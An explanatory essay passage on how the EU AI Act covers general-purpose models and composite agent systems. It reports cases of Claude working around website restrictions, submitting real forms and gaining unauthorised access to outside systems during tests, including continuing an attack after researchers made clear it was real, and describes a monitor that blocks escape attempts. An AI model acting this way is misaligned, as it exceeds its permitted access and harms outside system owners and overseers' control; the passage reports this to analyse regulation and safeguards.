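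Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models must document them and share information about them with businesses that build on them, with some exceptions for open-source models. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must also reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

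For systems, most duties depend on what the system is used for. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while software that orders stock for a shop generally isn't, even if both use the same model. The Act defines a system partly by its autonomy, but being a capable agent doesn't by itself make a system high-risk.

This leaves a gap for composite systems. Suppose a small company writes a harness that makes an existing model far better at acting by itself. The company hasn't trained anything, so it doesn't become the provider of a model with systemic risk. If the product's intended purpose isn't on the high-risk list, the company also has few duties as the provider of a system. And if agents from five companies form a network through a marketplace, it isn't clear that anyone has to test the network.

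The gap is narrower than it first looks, because the Act's criteria for systemic risk include a model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The accompanying voluntary code of practice also asks developers to run their evaluations with harnesses and tools like those they expect people to use. A developer that follows the code therefore has to consider systems that others will build, though it can only guess at those nobody has thought of yet.

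### Cutting the connection

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites, both in tests and in Anthropic's internal use. In October 2026 Anthropic reduced this risk by changing the system around the model, suspending live web access for its internal evaluations.

Some earlier incidents were more serious. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), some of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

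Those earlier incidents don't fit the picture of harmless parts forming a dangerous group. Anthropic's assessment found that each involved a single copy of Claude, which kept to its assigned exercise and didn't try to coordinate with others. Without an outside connection, the same behaviour would have been an ordinary test result. But the model also contributed to the danger. When researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still continued the attack.

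Anthropic had already put more safeguards around its models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike this program, removing the internet connection works even if nothing recognises the attempt, and it works whether or not the model counts as an agent.

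Offline evaluations are less realistic, because customers' agents will use live websites and a copy can't reproduce everything that happens on them. Running evaluations offline protects outsiders from the tests but doesn't change Claude's tendency to work around restrictions. For products that need the web, Anthropic has to train that tendency out of the model or limit what the model can do on the sites it visits.
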